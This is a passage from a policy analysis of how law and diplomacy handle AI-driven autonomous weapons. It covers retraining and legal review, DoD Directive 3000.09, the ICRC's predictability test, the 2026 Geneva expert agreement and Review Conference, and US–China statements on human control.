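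Retraining makes these reviews harder. Lockheed Martin's engineers could send a corrected policy to the X-62A within hours, and it isn't obvious whether lawyers should treat an aircraft updated this way as a new weapon. A tiny change to a neural network may alter what it does in a rare situation, and a large change may make no practical difference. Reviewers would learn more by running every new version through the same set of difficult encounters than by counting the changes to the software, though they could still miss a situation that nobody had included.

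In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons take no more than ten days once lawyers have the necessary information. Safety reviews of the same system for the same use should be repeated only when a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If the Pentagon extended this approach to fighters, someone would have to decide whether a retrained policy was a material change.

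Responsibility is also harder to assign when an agent surprises its own side. A commander who deliberately orders an attack on civilians commits a war crime, but one who deploys a carefully tested agent that then does something nobody foresaw may not, because war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, so victims may have a claim even if no individual is guilty.

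### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue update

The main American policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose latest published version dates from 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. All three forms of oversight could meet that standard.

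Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the risks and objects that it does not define an "appropriate" level. A flexible standard has some merit, because a person can do more in a planned strike than in a gun pass. But it also lets officials call almost any arrangement appropriate after the fact.

The directive is more specific about testing. It requires weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. The AlphaDogfight match fell far short of this, and a test against an adversarial policy would come closer. The directive also requires new tests if machine learning changes how the system operates. That would cover a retrained policy, and it makes same-day repairs difficult unless engineers can automate much of the testing.

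The directive is also meant to reduce unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. Examples include attacking a friendly aircraft, as the Patriot crews did, and causing civilian harm beyond what the law and the commander's orders allow. Winning an intended fight with a strange manoeuvre does not count as an unintended engagement.

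The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. A Heron-like agent that attacked only the aircraft its pilot had chosen would count as semi-autonomous, even if nobody understood its tactics, so it would not need the senior-level review that the directive requires for most autonomous weapons. The same software would need that review if it could choose among several aircraft, even though it would fly the same way.

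On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 rules remain the best public guide.

Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) calls for faster adoption of AI but also for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An operator could correct the system before it did harm in a missile engagement, but in a gun pass the correction would usually come after the fight.

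### The Red Cross on unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. The treaty would restrict all others, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In its 2021 position, the ICRC described an unpredictable weapon as one whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

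This test concerns effects, so the X-62A's unfamiliar turn away from a simulated missile would probably pass, while an agent that chose its own ground targets for reasons nobody could reconstruct would probably fail. An agent with a hidden flaw like KataGo's is harder to judge because its effects may be predictable only until an enemy finds the flaw.

How much understanding is "sufficient" remains open. Commanders use unguided shells without being able to predict where each one will land, but they can predict how widely the shells will scatter. A comparable standard for a combat agent would require knowing how often the agent attacks the wrong object and under what conditions engineers measured that rate.

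The ICRC's proposed restrictions on other autonomous weapons include effective supervision and the ability to intervene in time. A fast agent would have more difficulty meeting these requirements than complying with the ban on unpredictable weapons. A gun pass might be perfectly predictable yet impossible for a supervisor to interrupt, so a government would have to argue that approving the target was the decisive moment and that a person controlled it.

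### What the Geneva experts agreed

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group adopted these elements by consensus on 4 September 2026.

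The parties now have an agreed description of the weapons they are discussing. In March, the Congressional Research Service reported that they did not yet have one. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described the weapons as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) says all 128 parties agreed on the basic elements of the final definition.

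On the last day, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it to do, according to the United Nations transcript. He said it excludes weapons that engage a specific target or group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people choose only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the description covers the weapon.

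Under this reading, a commander who told an agent to attack "those two fighters" would be choosing specific targets. An order to attack "any enemy fighter in this area" would leave the choice to the machine. As with the American directive, the distinction depends on who selects the targets, regardless of how the agent fights.

The experts also agreed that people must exercise control and judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. Presenting the report a few days later, in den Bosch said that its measures for reducing risk also require people to be able to understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. These remarks come from the transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The requirement resembles the ICRC's test and would allow an unexplained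 manoeuvre if its effects were clear.

Several governments thought the final text too weak. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. In January, the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will had reported that some participants wanted to restore language on predictability and reliability to an earlier draft.

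One of the gaps, the review of modified systems, matters especially for agents that keep learning, because retraining is a modification or something close to it. France said that experts still had to discuss legal reviews of modified systems, technical standards for tests, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. The United States also said that the group needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

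The agreed wording also allows very different practices. Türkiye put on record that "control and human judgment" should not require constant direct control, and that a system may perform autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised. Other governments use stricter language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

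### The Review Conference and the case for a treaty

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether that instrument should be legally binding. It did not give them a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude by the end of 2026.

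Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection could block the proposal. Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

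Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

Supporters of a treaty argue that national policies will diverge without one. Austria wants common rules because separate interpretations could undermine the law, and it warned that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disagreements. Switzerland prefers a binding agreement but would accept a mix of binding and political commitments. South Africa also called for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text in August.

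Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones in its war with Russia, was among the states that backed or were willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. A country can use autonomous technology and still want limits that would also apply to its enemy.

Russia replies that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that nobody has given convincing reasons for new restrictions. It argues that autonomous weapons can make it easier to comply with the law, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. India warns against stigmatising new technology or obstructing legitimate research. Türkiye rejects the experts' work as a basis for a binding treaty. The United States told the September meeting that it wanted more detailed work on how existing law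 applies, with additional sessions and specialist subgroups.

China's position is less clear. At the same meeting it supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate everyone could accept, but did not say whether those rules should be binding. France was willing to negotiate and also willing to accept a weaker mandate if consensus required it.

The argument that existing law is enough is strongest for how a weapon fights. A rule against attacking civilians covers a learned tactic as well as any other, and a treaty that listed forbidden manoeuvres would soon be out of date. The argument is weaker for testing and review, because existing law gives little guidance on how often to retest a learned policy that engineers keep changing. Detailed standards could fill that gap without being part of a treaty.

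Enforcement would be difficult in either case. An inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a person's approval, and a software update could change whether it does overnight. A state could record every approval and show the records to investigators, but doing so would reveal much about how it fights. Rules on human control are therefore harder to enforce than a ban on a visible object such as a mine.

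Supporters of a treaty could also leave the consensus process. Governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through separate negotiations, without several major military powers. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could establish a norm and bind its members, but it would not restrain the countries with the most advanced combat agents unless they joined. South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the talks for similar reasons.

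### Two accounts of the talks in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed human control when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

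China's account was not limited to weapons. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

Both governments have therefore endorsed human control in principle, but one side's oral account is a weak basis for holding the other to it. The wording is also vague enough to cover every form of oversight. One air force could consider a person "involved" because an officer chose the patrol area that morning, while another could require a pilot to approve every shot.
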